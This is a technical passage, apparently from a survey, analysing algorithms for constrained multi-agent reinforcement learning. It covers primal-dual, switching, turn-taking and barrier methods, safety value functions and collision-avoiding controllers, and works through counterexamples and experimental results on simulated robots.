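In their matching game, where the discount factor is 1/2, the scores for matches on action 0 and on action 1 must each reach 1/8. The primal-dual method starts with both agents always choosing action 0. The second score is then zero, so its multiplier rises, and in the next round both agents choose action 1. They then switch actions together every round. One score is zero in each round, so the algorithm never produces a feasible policy.

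But if both agents use the same randomly picked round, they always match and choose each action half the time. Their expected reward is 2, the most any joint policy can earn, and both expected scores are 1, far above 1/8. The theorem's violation measure is still 1/8 in every round because it drops negative numbers before averaging, so a surplus in one round can't make up for a deficit in another.

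By that measure, however, the theorem contradicts its own example. When both agents toss fair coins, each score is 1/2, which gives a margin of 3/8. With $\Delta = 3/4$, both caps are 14.7, and the weighted violation is $14.7/8$, or about 1.83, in every round, but the bound approaches 1.5 as $T$ grows. The error is in a late step of the proof, which compares the algorithm's multipliers with reference multipliers. The comparison requires the same reference multipliers in every round, but the proof chooses new ones each round, depending on which floor the current policy misses.

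With fixed reference multipliers, the same argument bounds the violation of the average scores. The term $2\Delta$ is then also unnecessary. The deterministic policies that the agents find in each round are optimal even among correlated policies, so the algorithm behaves as it would for a single agent that controls the whole team, whose problem has no duality gap. The corrected result is that a shared random pick approaches the best correlated policy, in both reward and constraints, at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

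The method is therefore well suited only to teams with a shared signal. If the agents in the example pick their rounds privately, each chooses action 0 with probability 1/2. They satisfy both constraints but earn only 1, while the best product policy earns 5/4.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples, up to a logarithmic factor, when the agents must learn from experience.

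### Switching between reward and safety

Their second algorithm has no multipliers and extends CRPO, the single-agent method that switches between reward and cost updates. The agents check the safety scores in random order. If they find one below its floor by more than a tolerance, they take a step to improve it; otherwise they take a step to improve the reward. The random order keeps the updates from all going to the same score. All agents update simultaneously, each changing only its own action probabilities with a natural gradient step. The algorithm outputs a policy picked at random from the rounds in which the agents took a reward step.

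Because each agent looks only at the effect of its own action, it can misjudge what several changes will do together. An agent's local advantage is the advantage of its own action (the gain over the current policy), averaged over what the others may do. The advantage gap $G$ is the largest possible difference between the advantage of a joint action and the sum of the local ones. For $M$ agents, the shortfall in reward and the violation are both at most of the order of

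$$\sqrt{\frac{M}{T(1-\gamma)^5}} + \frac{G}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof does not assume Slater's condition, and the number of samples is of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. For a single agent, $G$ is zero, and the remaining term improves on the earlier bound for CRPO by a factor of $\sqrt{SA(1-\gamma)}$, with $S$ states and $A$ actions.

The second term can make the bound useless for a team that has to coordinate. In the example with two scores, suppose the agents choose action 0 with probabilities $p$ and $q$. If both choose it, the joint advantage for the first score exceeds the sum of the local advantages by $(1-p)(1-q)$, which approaches 1 when both probabilities are small. Including its constant, the term for the scores is then $2/(1-\gamma)^2 = 8$, although no score can exceed 2. The theorem also sets the tolerance at more than 8, so the constraints would have no effect on an algorithm with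 these settings.

The algorithm nevertheless solves this example with a different tolerance. Chen and colleagues tighten the floors slightly and start near $p = q = 1/4$, one of the two best product policies. While both probabilities are below 1/2, reward steps lower them, because the agents match more often if they both favour action 1. When the first score gets too close to its floor, a safety step raises both probabilities again. With a step size of 0.001, the theorem for this example guarantees that both probabilities are within 0.014 of 1/4 after about 51,000 rounds, and that every policy from then on is feasible. In their simulations, the policies were feasible after 2,500 rounds. In this game, the switching method therefore holds a nearly optimal product policy, while the primal-dual method never holds a feasible policy.

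Their other example has the opposite outcome. The agents now earn 1 only if both choose action 0, and the single safety score, which counts all matches, must reach 1.8 out of 2. The optimum is always to choose action 0, and the primal-dual method finds it in its first round because it is also the best policy without the constraint.

The switching method fails if the agents start with probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.2 and 0.8. Their score is too low, so both try to match more often. Agent 1 moves towards action 0, which agent 2 currently prefers, while agent 2 moves towards action 1. The probabilities still add up to 1 as both approach 1/2, where the score is 1 and neither agent can improve it alone.

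Agents are unlikely to start exactly on this line, but a short calculation shows that other starting points also miss the optimum. If the initial probabilities add up to less than 1, small safety steps lead the agents to agree on action 1, which satisfies the constraint but earns almost nothing. Reward steps then raise both probabilities, but only to about 0.053, because beyond that the agents mismatch too often. The resulting policy is feasible, but its reward is about 0.006 out of a possible 2. Only agents whose initial probabilities add up to more than 1 find the optimum.

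### Taking turns

When agents have separate rewards, researchers usually try to prove convergence to a constrained Nash equilibrium. Alatur and colleagues give an algorithm for potential games that changes one agent's policy at a time. In every round, each agent computes a feasible policy whose value is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best it can achieve while the others hold their policies fixed. This is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process. The agent that would gain the most then switches to its new policy. The algorithm stops when no agent would gain more than $\varepsilon/2$ by switching to its computed policy, so no feasible change by a single agent can gain it more than $\varepsilon$.

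The potential limits the number of rounds because it rises by exactly an agent's gain whenever that agent changes its policy. With $n$ agents, $H$ steps per episode and rewards of at most 1 per step, the potential can rise by at most $nH$ above its starting value. Each change adds more than $\varepsilon/2$, so there can be at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ changes.

In the game with reward $3-p-q+3pq$, suppose the agents start at $p = q = 0.4$. Either agent would gain 0.12 by always choosing action 2, so let agent 1 do this. Agent 2 can then raise its probability of action 2 only to 0.5, which gains 0.2. Neither agent can now gain by changing its policy alone, so the team is at an equilibrium with a reward of 3, below the optimal 3.09.

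The agents must start from a feasible policy and keep every later policy feasible. Alatur and colleagues warn that if an agent's solver may exceed the limit even slightly, the process can get stuck at an infeasible policy.

If the agents don't know the transition probabilities, they must estimate them from samples. With a simulator that can start from any state, the leading term of the number of samples is, up to logarithmic factors,

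$$\frac{n\,S\,H^8\sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^3\zeta^2},$$

where agent $i$ has $A_i$ actions and $\zeta$ is the strong Slater constant, the margin that every agent can keep whatever the others do. The sum is a great advantage over treating the team as one agent. For ten agents with five actions each, it is 50, whereas there are almost ten million joint actions. The strong condition is necessary for this bound because each agent has to solve its problem against many different policies of the others, and the single-agent solver needs a margin every time.

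Without a simulator, the agents can explore safely by using DOPE, the single-agent method that stays feasible during training. The bound then becomes

$$\frac{n\,S^2H^{10}\sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^5c^2}.$$

Here $c$ is a margin no larger than $\zeta$. For any policies the other agents might hold during the process, each agent must have a policy that keeps this margin. This is a strong requirement, since an agent needs a new safe policy whenever the others change theirs.

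For two agents with two actions each, ten states, ten steps, an error of 1 and margins of 1, the two bounds are about $8\times10^9$ and $8\times10^{12}$ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both results cover only one constraint because of a limitation in the single-agent solvers. A better solver would directly improve the bounds.

### A feasible set that moves during training

Taking turns to learn is impractical when agents can't communicate or don't want to cooperate. But if they all learn at once, the set of policies open to each agent changes during training.

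In the same game, suppose $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$. The cost is 0.48, and agent 1 could raise $p$ to 0.83 without exceeding the limit. Agent 2 then learns that action 2 yields a high reward and raises $q$ to 0.65. The cost is now 0.52, and the highest feasible $p$ has fallen to 0.77. Agent 1's policy hasn't changed, but it has become infeasible. Agent 1 can't see $q$, and its earlier data describe rewards and costs that no longer apply. The single-agent theorems assume a fixed environment, so they give no guarantee here.

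Agents can also violate the constraint by each using the same slack. At $p = q = 0.7$, the cost is 0.49, and either agent alone could safely raise its probability to 0.714. If both do, the cost is 0.51.

*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* deals with this by keeping each round's changes small. Its algorithm replaces the original problem with a sequence of easier ones. If $\Phi$ is the potential and $\pi_t$ the current joint policy, the agents next aim for the solution of

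$$\max_\pi\ \Phi(\pi) - \frac{\|\pi-\pi_t\|^2}{2\eta}\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) + \frac{\|\pi-\pi_t\|^2}{2\eta} + \beta \le d.$$

The squared distance from the current policy lowers the objective and tightens the constraint. If $\eta$ is small enough, it makes the problem convex, although the original problem is not. The exact solution is always feasible, with a margin of at least $\beta$.

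When an agent changes its policy, its own reward changes at the same rate as the potential. Each agent can therefore compute its part of the gradient without knowing the potential, using the shared cost and its own actions and rewards. Within each round, the agents take many small steps and switch between reward and cost, as in CRPO. Their next policies must all come from the same randomly chosen step, so the agents still need a common source of randomness.

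With exact gradients, the algorithm passes through an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium within $O(1/\varepsilon^4)$ steps ($O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ rounds of $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ steps each). With sampled data, it needs about $1/\varepsilon^7$ samples, and the guarantee holds in expectation. The proof does not show which round has the equilibrium in either case. For independent learning without constraints, Mao and co-authors obtained a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^{4.5}$ in 2022.

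The agents must start from a policy with a cost strictly below the limit, and the starting distribution must cover every state they could later visit. The theorem also assumes a uniform Slater condition, which requires that from any strictly feasible policy, the agents can gain a fixed margin by a move short enough that the distance penalty doesn't cancel it. This excludes games with a feasible policy that is a local minimum of the cost and lies arbitrarily close to the limit. The cost must be the same for all agents because each must judge from its own observations whether the team is within the limit.

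### A barrier at the limit

The small steps within each round of that algorithm may violate the constraint. Jordan and Kamgarpour avoid this in one-shot potential games by adding a logarithmic barrier to each player's payoff. If $x$ is the joint strategy and the safety scores $c_j(x)$ must stay above the floors $\alpha_j$, player $i$ takes gradient steps to increase

$$u_i(x) + \eta\sum_j \log\bigl(c_j(x)-\alpha_j\bigr).$$

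The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a score approaches its floor. Since every player adds the same barrier, the game remains a potential game, and when all players step simultaneously, they together take one gradient step on the new potential.

The barrier alone doesn't prevent a large step from crossing the limit. The players therefore keep their step size at or below

$$\frac{\text{smallest margin}}{2mB^2},$$

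where $m$ is the number of players and $B$ bounds the slopes of the payoffs and scores. Under this rule, each step leaves at least half of the smallest margin. Every player sees the scores, so all of them can calculate the same step size without exchanging messages.

The players pass through an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium within on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ steps, and every strategy along the way is feasible. A comparable method without constraints needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. The extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$ comes from the small steps taken near the constraint limit. The theorem assumes exact gradients, payoffs and scores that are concave in each player's own strategy, and a strictly feasible start. It also assumes that, near this limit, some direction raises the scores at or above a minimum rate. The theorem doesn't cover Markov games.

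The barrier method can come close to the optimum from a start where turn-taking misses it. In the game with reward $3-p-q+3pq$, starting again at $p = q = 0.4$ and with $\eta = 0.01$, the players raise their probabilities together and settle at about 0.70, with a reward of 3.08. The barrier acts like a multiplier equal to $\eta$ divided by the margin, and this multiplier is about 1.6 where the players settle. It rises as soon as the margin shrinks, which keeps the players from drifting away, whereas an ordinary multiplier rises only after the players have spent time above the limit.

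The result still depends on where the players start. If they start at $p = q = 0.3$, each player gains by choosing action 2 less often, so both probabilities fall to 0 and the reward is 3.

### What the agents must know and share

| Method | What each agent observes | Coordination | Starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps over a network | States, all actions, own reward and costs | Messages between neighbours | May be infeasible |
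| Primal-dual, solved in every round | States, own reward and scores | Messages and one shared random pick | None needed |
| Switching | States, own reward and scores | Messages and one shared random pick | May be infeasible |
| Taking turns | Others' policies, or samples while the others hold still | Agreement on who moves | Feasible |
| Independent learning | States, own actions and reward, shared cost | A common random choice of step | Strictly feasible |
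| Logarithmic barrier | Own gradients, all scores | None during play | Strictly feasible |

Even the last two methods require some agreement in advance, because all agents must run the same algorithm with matching settings. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* acknowledges that this can be seen as implicit coordination. The assumption is reasonable for a fleet of vehicles from one manufacturer, but less so for competing firms.

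### Beyond potential games

Fewer results cover games without a potential. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* reports that Ding and co-authors proved regret bounds in 2023 for episodic two-player zero-sum constrained Markov games. Chen, Ma and Zhou introduced constrained correlated equilibria in 2022, along with a primal-dual algorithm for learning them in general constrained Markov games. Correlated equilibria are a natural target for such methods because agents that all use their policies from the same randomly chosen round are following a correlated policy.

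Alatur and colleagues prove that fixing the Lagrange multipliers and subtracting the same multiplier-weighted costs from every agent's reward turns a constrained potential game into an unconstrained one. The agents could then look for a Nash equilibrium with any established method for potential games, adjusting the multipliers from time to time. But because of the duality gap, an equilibrium of the penalised game may be infeasible even at the best multipliers. In the paper's two-agent example, this happens when both agents always choose action 2.

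### When learners reach the global optimum

Some of these methods converge to the global optimum if the game has enough structure. The switching method's error term disappears when its advantage gap is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the long-run value of a joint action is always a sum of one term per agent.

The two risk-takers from the introduction are such a team. Their probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ may add up to at most 0.3, and the optimum, worth 0.6, gives agent 2 the whole budget because its risks earn 2 instead of 1. In the switching method with step size $\alpha$, each reward step multiplies agent 1's odds of taking the risk by $e^{\alpha}$ and agent 2's by $e^{2\alpha}$, while each safety step divides both odds by $e^{\alpha}$. Reward steps therefore raise agent 2's odds relative to agent 1's, and safety steps keep the total risk near 0.3 without changing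 the ratio of the odds. As long as both agents start with positive probabilities, the budget gradually passes to agent 2.

Turn-taking may fail to reach the optimum even in this simple team. If both agents start at 0, agent 2 moves first because it has more to gain, and it takes the whole budget, which is optimal. But if agent 1 starts at 0.2, agent 2 can take only the remaining 0.1, and the team stays at a reward of 0.4.

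The barrier method converges close to the optimum from any strictly feasible start. With $\eta = 0.01$, it converges to $p_1 = 0$ and $p_2 = 0.295$. It works because the potential is concave and the feasible set is convex, so every stationary point is a global optimum.

With several states, the reward is generally not concave in the policy, but the switching method can still succeed. Its advantage gap is zero if the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all sums of one term per agent. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau assume this structure in their 2021 existence theorem, but collision avoidance lacks it. In a game with this structure, only each agent's own action probabilities matter, so there is no duality gap. The linear programme that treats the team as one agent then gives an optimal product policy if each agent uses its own action probabilities from the solution.

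## Proofs for constraints that must hold at every step

A limit on expected total cost does not rule out a crash. Suppose a crash costs 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the limit on the expected discounted total is 0.01. A car that is certain to crash at step 500 has an expected discounted total of about 0.007, so its policy is feasible. A limit of 0 would exclude every crash, but it violates the Slater condition, on which many of the theorems rely.

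An alternative is to constrain the states. Li and Azizan use a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and require every visited state to be safe. The main difficulty is that some safe states inevitably lead to a violation.

### States from which it is too late to stop

Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at 4 metres per second, and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. In each one-second step it covers a distance equal to its speed at the start of the step, so it needs $4+3+2+1 = 10$ metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from the wall and brakes fully, it is 4 metres away after one second and 1 metre away after two, and it hits the wall in the third. At 8 metres it has not violated any constraint, but no action can prevent the crash. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*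 (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses a braking model of this kind to test a learning method.

A controlled invariant set is a set of safe states in which the agent always has some action that keeps it in the set. The largest such set contains every state from which the agent can stay safe forever. For a vehicle with whole-number speed $v$, this set consists of the states at least $v(v+1)/2$ metres from the wall. At 8 metres, the highest speed in the set is therefore 3 metres per second.

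To find such sets in general, Li and Azizan use a safety value function. If policy $\pi$ leads from state $s$ through the states $s_0 = s, s_1, s_2$ and so on, its safety value is

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \min_{t\ge 0}\ \gamma_h^{\,t+1}\,h(s_t),$$

where $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. (When no term is the smallest, the minimum stands for the limit that the terms approach.) Let $h$ be the distance to the wall, counted as negative beyond it, and let $\gamma_h = 0.9$. Under full braking from 8 metres, the distances are 8, 4, 1, −1 and −2, where the vehicle stops. The lowest term is $-2\times 0.9^5$, so the safety value is about −1.18. From 10 metres the distance never becomes negative, and the value is 0.

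Discounting reduces the weight of a late violation but cannot change its sign, so a crash at step 500 still gives a negative value. With an expected total, the same crash can add so little that the total stays below the limit.

The function satisfies a recursive equation. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \gamma_h \min\bigl\{h(s),\ V_h^\pi\bigl(f(s,\pi(s))\bigr)\bigr\}.$$

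In other words, the value is the worse of the present state and the future, discounted once. In the example, the value is −1.8 where the vehicle comes to rest, and each step back along its path multiplies it by 0.9, which gives −1.62, −1.46, −1.31 and finally −1.18. Because of the discount, the equation has exactly one solution, and repeatedly applying the right side to any initial guess converges to it. Replacing the policy's action by the best action gives

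$$V_h^*(s) = \gamma_h \min\bigl\{h(s),\ \max_a V_h^*\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\bigr\},$$

and the states where $V_h^*$ is not negative form the largest controlled invariant set.

### Feasibility as a property of states

When a constraint applies to every state, one can determine feasibility state by state, whereas under a limit on an expected total, a policy's feasibility depends on where the agent is likely to start. Once the agent knows the largest controlled invariant set, it only has to avoid actions that lead out of it. This leaves an ordinary decision problem with fewer actions, so in a finite model some deterministic policy is best from every state in the set, and Bellman's principle holds again.

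This also removes the duality gap for teams that see the full state, because some optimal joint policy is then deterministic, so the agents gain nothing from a shared signal. The remaining difficulty is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that, for a single agent, safety during learning need not reduce the final reward. A safety filter checks each action and replaces any that would be unsafe. If the filter is permissive enough, standard learning algorithms still converge, and the policy they find, when used with the same filter, earns as much in the long run as the best safe policy. Permissiveness matters because a filter that made the vehicle start braking 20 metres from the wall would be just as safe but would exclude policies that brake later and arrive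 sooner.

An agent can compute the safe set before it optimises reward or while it does so. Li and Azizan consider the first option reasonable when the states fit in a table. They expect it to work poorly with neural networks, because the network learns the safety values from the states a cautious policy visits, and a reward-seeking policy visits different ones. Their method therefore computes the safe set while optimising reward.

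### Safety first, one agent at a time

Li and Azizan give each agent two policies, a safety policy that ignores reward and a task policy that the agent follows. Their theory assumes that the agents share one reward, the model is finite and transitions are deterministic. They say the theory extends to closed and bounded continuous spaces.

In each round, the algorithm computes the safety value of the agents' current joint safety policy and puts the agents in random order. The first agent chooses, in every state, the action that leads to the next state with the highest safety value, given what the others currently do. Each later agent does the same, taking into account the new choices of the agents before it. With $n$ agents and $C$ actions each, this takes $nC$ comparisons per state instead of $C^n$. No update lowers the safety value of any state, so the values converge. The result is a Nash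 equilibrium on the safety value function, where no agent can raise the team's safety value by changing its own safety policy.

The team has so far certified the states whose safety value is not negative. Each task policy copies the safety policy outside this certified set. Inside it, the agents again take turns, and each picks the action with the highest long-run reward among those that keep the next state in the set. An agent always has a permitted action, because its current one remains permitted. The certified set never shrinks as the safety policies improve, so a new safety policy does not by itself make a permitted action forbidden.

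The theorem states that the task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, game theory's usual term for a constrained Nash equilibrium. Within the final certified set, no agent can raise the common reward by a change that keeps the team in the set. A team that starts in this set never violates the constraint.

The reward at this equilibrium can be lower than the best safe reward, even if every state is safe. Suppose both agents start with action 1 in the game of Alatur and colleagues, with its cost limit removed. The team earns 3, and either agent would lower that reward by switching alone, so the algorithm stops there, although the team would earn 4 if both agents chose action 2.

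### When the certified set is too small

The safety stage has the same weakness. Suppose one agent controls the vehicle's left brake and another controls the right, and braking on only one side makes a moving vehicle swerve off the road within a second. Let $h$ be 1 until an accident happens and −1 from then on. At 11 metres from the wall and 4 metres per second, the vehicle can stop in time if both agents brake.

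If the initial safety policy is never to brake, the vehicle hits the wall in the third second, which gives a safety value of $-0.9^4$, about −0.66. If only one agent brakes, the vehicle crashes in the first second and the value falls to $-0.9^2 = -0.81$. So neither agent changes its policy, whatever order they move in. The equilibrium certifies the vehicle only when it stands still or drives away from the wall. From 11 metres, the task policies copy the safety policies and let the vehicle hit the wall. If the agents had started with "always brake", they would have certified every state from which the vehicle can stop.

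Li and Azizan acknowledge that their method gives up the global optimum for speed. They call the final set the "maximal identifiable" controlled invariant set, although the example shows that it depends on the initial policy. Outside this set, the agents cannot distinguish states that no joint policy can keep safe from those that better coordination would keep safe, so they try to make both as safe as possible. For the two brakes, a joint search would find the largest set with little computation. For large teams, some loss of optimality is hard to avoid because finding a feasible joint policy is NP-hard for many kinds of constraints.

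### Controllers that are safe by construction

If the agents' dynamics are known, a fixed controller can enforce the constraint, so that only the choice of goals has to be learned. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for teams of robots and drones that must not collide. Every eight steps, a learned planner gives each agent a nearby target position. A controller with no learned parts then turns the target into a safe movement.

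Here a constraint has the form $h(s)\le 0$, with the sign reversed. The controller adds a slack variable $\mu\ge 0$, the room left before the constraint is violated, and keeps the sum $c = h(s)+\mu$ at zero. The states and slacks for which it is zero form a surface, the constraint manifold. The controller chooses the agent's movement and the change in the slack together, as

$$-J^{\dagger}\psi \;-\; \lambda J^{\dagger}c \;+\; B\,u_{\text{ref}}.$$

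The drift $\psi$ is the rate at which $c$ would change without the agent's control, and the matrix $J$ describes how the control affects $c$. The pseudo-inverse $J^\dagger$ converts a desired change in $c$ into a control. The first term cancels the drift, and the second, with a positive constant $\lambda$, corrects small errors. The third moves the agent towards its target $u_{\text{ref}}$, but only in the directions given by $B$, which leave $c$ unchanged.

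The limit on how fast the slack can shrink falls to zero as the slack does, so the slack never reaches zero. For example, suppose a robot can set its speed directly and its slack is the distance to a wall. If the slack can shrink by at most half its size per second, the robot may approach at up to 4 metres per second from 8 metres away, but only at up to 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre.

Liu and co-authors (2025) had already proved for one agent that this controller makes the safe set forward invariant, meaning that an agent starting in the set never leaves it. Guo and colleagues extend the result to several agents. The other agents' movements affect only the drift, which each agent cancels for itself. Every agent therefore satisfies its own constraints, and together these constraints cover all possible collisions. The agents do not need to find an equilibrium on safety first.

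Control barrier functions, a more established method, also limit how quickly an agent may approach the boundary of a safe set. They usually require solving a small optimisation problem at every step. Guo and colleagues estimate that training takes about 137 hours with such a controller and 9.4 hours on the same hardware with their own, which only has to evaluate a formula. Learned barrier functions are more flexible, but Guo and colleagues point out that these generally lack a formal guarantee.

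### What the forward-invariance proof assumes

The theorem requires that the dynamics are known and that each agent's controls affect only its own motion. Agents must observe the positions and velocities of their neighbours, and a control that satisfies the constraints must exist within the limits of the motors and brakes. A rank condition also requires that each agent can independently influence all the constraints currently at their limit. An agent that moves in a plane and controls two accelerations can therefore have at most two constraints at their limit, so the proof does not cover such an agent when three neighbours are all at the minimum distance.

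The assumption that a safe control exists excludes states from which it is too late to stop. To avoid such states, Guo and colleagues add a braking margin to the minimum distance between two agents. This margin is a fixed distance plus $v^2/(2a)$, where $v$ is the speed at which the agents approach each other and $a$ is their braking capacity. With the margin, a state that would lead to a crash already violates the constraint. The safety value function has the same effect, but it has to be computed, while the margin is given by a formula.

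The formula holds in continuous time, and the stopping distance it gives can be too short when time advances in discrete steps. For the vehicle with a speed of 4 and a braking capacity of 1, it gives 8 metres, but with one-second steps the vehicle needs 10. Without the fixed distance, the vehicle at 8 metres would just satisfy the constraint and still hit the wall.

The braking margin also doesn't quite fit the other conditions when agents control their acceleration. Its rate of change depends on the neighbour's acceleration, which an agent that observes only positions and velocities does not know. The margin also depends on the square of the approach speed, so an agent's acceleration has no immediate effect on it when that speed is zero, and the rank condition fails at boundary points where this happens.

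In simulations, between 98.6 and 99.9 per cent of the agents stayed safe throughout. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to discrete time steps, too many constraints at their limit, errors in the estimated positions of neighbours, and each agent considering only its nearest few neighbours. The theorem's assumptions exclude all four.

The same simulations show that a safety guarantee implies little about reward. In a task where agents must spread out over several goals, the safe controller without the learned planner kept 97.6 per cent of the agents safe, but only 49 per cent also reached a goal. With the planner, 87 per cent did. Because the controller never changes, training the planner is an unconstrained problem in a fixed environment, and Guo and colleagues argue that standard algorithms therefore keep their convergence guarantees. For a team, those guarantees generally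 don't cover convergence to the global optimum. The fixed controller may also prevent movements that the best safe policy would use.

### Learned boundaries and wrong models

When the dynamics are unknown, an agent has to learn which states are safe. Hao and colleagues train a network to estimate a risk function $F$ for a single agent. If $q(s)$ measures how unsafe a state is, from 0 for a safe state towards 1 for a severe violation, then

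$$F(s) = q(s) + \gamma\,\bigl(1-q(s)\bigr)\,\mathbb E\bigl[F(s')\bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The exact function is zero precisely where the current policy stays safe for ever, and under a deterministic policy the agent never leaves this set of states.

A network can only approximate this function, which brings back the problem with discounting. If $q$ is 1 for every unsafe state, $F$ equals $\gamma^N$ when the first violation is $N$ steps away. This is 0.73 for a violation in three steps at $\gamma = 0.9$, but 0.007 for one in 500 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, which can't be distinguished from zero if the network has an error of 0.01. The safety value function has the same weakness when a network estimates it. In the form that Li and Azizan use, its exact value is zero in every state that stays safe forever, so any negative error makes such a state look unsafe. They note that their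 method also works with other versions of the function, which include an extra term in $h(s)$. Their practical algorithm, MADAC, replaces the exact sets with networks and a Lagrange multiplier, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, their policy updates first reach nearly the lowest achievable risk, which may not be zero, and then an approximate stationary point. In their braking task, the learned policy was safe from all 15 starting states they tested. Its average cost was about 1 per cent above the optimum, which they could calculate because the task is small. On four more complex simulated robots, constraint violation rates averaged 0.3 to 4.9 per cent, depending on the task.

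A known model avoids these estimation errors, but the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If rain halves the vehicle's braking power, the vehicle needs 18 metres to stop instead of 10, and a controller that relies on the old figure will certify as safe some states from which a crash is inevitable. An algorithm that learns from measured costs would eventually detect the change, but only through collisions.

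Random disturbances are a problem even if the model is correct. If normally distributed noise affects the vehicle's speed at every step, a violation has positive probability from every state, so no state is certain to remain safe forever. A designer then has to assume a bound on the noise or accept a small probability of violation. The second option is again a limit on an expectation, because the probability of a violation is the expected value of a variable that is 1 if a violation happens and 0 otherwise.

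## Experiments in simulation, on robots and with language models

Most of the theorems so far don't cover teams of neural networks that control a simulated robot, because the states are continuous and a network can't represent every policy. Nobody can compute the optimum either, so researchers compare methods by the return (the total reward of an episode) and the cost that trained policies achieve. None of the robot studies below computed the best feasible return, so they can't show how close any method came to it.

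### Updating one agent after another

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, introduced MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which later papers use as baselines. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls MACPO the first safe learning algorithm for several agents that needs no model of the environment. The agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits on them. An agent's costs depend on the state and its own action, so other agents affect them only by changing the state.

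MACPO extends Constrained Policy Optimization, the single-agent method from 2017, by letting the agents change their policies one at a time in random order. This works because of an identity for the advantage. For two agents,

$$A(s,a_1,a_2) = A^1(s,a_1) + A^2(s,a_1,a_2),$$

where the last term is the gain from agent 2's action given what agent 1 has already chosen. The identity holds in every game. The switching method of Chen and colleagues has an error term because its agents all move at once and ignore each other's changes. MACPO's agents avoid that error by taking earlier changes into account.

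The advantages describe the current policy, so they become unreliable as the agents move away from it. Each agent therefore pays a penalty for distance. It maximises its expected advantage minus $\nu D$, where $D$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its old and new action probabilities in any state (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ), and

$$\nu = \frac{4\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

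Adding a similar term to the predicted cost covers the worst case for each constraint. Each agent's moves are also kept small enough to guarantee that the other agents' costs stay within their limits.

The theorem of Gu and colleagues states that the team's reward never falls from one round to the next and that every policy meets every limit. The proof also needs the starting policy to be feasible, a condition missing from the theorem.

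Even with such a start, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the team gets near the global optimum. Without the cost limit in Alatur and colleagues' game, a team that starts with action 1 stays there, as it does under Li and Azizan's method. A joint switch to action 2 would gain 1, but the identity splits this into a loss of 1 for the agent that moves first and a gain of 2 for the other, so whichever agent goes first doesn't switch.

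The safety rule can also stop the agents from improving a poor joint policy. Suppose two agents each have a limit of 0.3 on their own cost. Each can choose a safe action or one of two risky actions, which both cost 1 but earn 1 and 2 respectively. If both agents take the lower-earning risky action 30 per cent of the time, both are exactly at their limits. The rule lets each agent change its policy only in proportion to the other agent's slack, which is zero, so neither can change anything. They earn half of what they could at the same cost, even though both of the theorem's guarantees hold.

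### From the theorem to the code

Gu and colleagues can't run this procedure with neural networks, because finding the largest divergence would mean checking every state. Their code instead limits the average divergence over sampled states. It replaces the reward and the costs with linear approximations, solves the resulting small problem, and shortens the step until there is an improvement on the sampled data within the limits. If no permitted step exists, the agent takes a step that only lowers its cost.

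The code allows larger steps than the proof supports. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, $\nu$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage. On one group of tasks, the code allows each agent an average divergence of 0.0065. If a step used this allowance in full, the penalty in the theorem would be at least 257 times the largest advantage, while the agent's total predicted gain can't exceed 200 times the largest advantage. The exact procedure would reject every such step, so the code gives up the guarantee in order to learn in a reasonable time.

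The experiments also start from unsafe policies, which the proof excludes. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) draws the sensible conclusion that sampling error, local approximations and short line searches leave MACPO's practical updates without a guarantee on every trajectory. (Even the exact theorem covers only expected costs.)

MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces the constrained subproblem with multipliers and uses a simple clipping rule to keep steps small. It needs less computation, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that it doesn't guarantee hard constraints. It is also unclear how much its multipliers adapt. Gu and colleagues publish a step size of 0.001 for them, but Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, report $10^{-7}$ in the official code. If each update moves the multiplier by the step size times the violation,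 then at that rate a constant violation of 100 would raise it by only 0.1 in 10,000 updates. The method would then be close to using a fixed penalty, which adjustable multipliers are supposed to improve on.

### Results on simulated robots

Gu and colleagues built test tasks by dividing the joints of a simulated robot among several agents, usually two to six. A four-legged "ant" incurs a cost of 1 at each step when it comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or topples over. A running "cheetah" must stay away from moving obstacles. The paper gives cost limits of 0.2 for the ant, 1 for a longer ant with more segments, 5 for the cheetah and 30 for a task in which two robot arms put a peg into a hole.

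The paper compares two new methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with three that ignore costs (IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO), using five random seeds. Both new methods brought the costs down to zero or nearly zero, while the other three violated the limits heavily. The paper shows the returns only as curves. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally had higher returns than MACPO, and no method exceeded HAPPO's return on any task.

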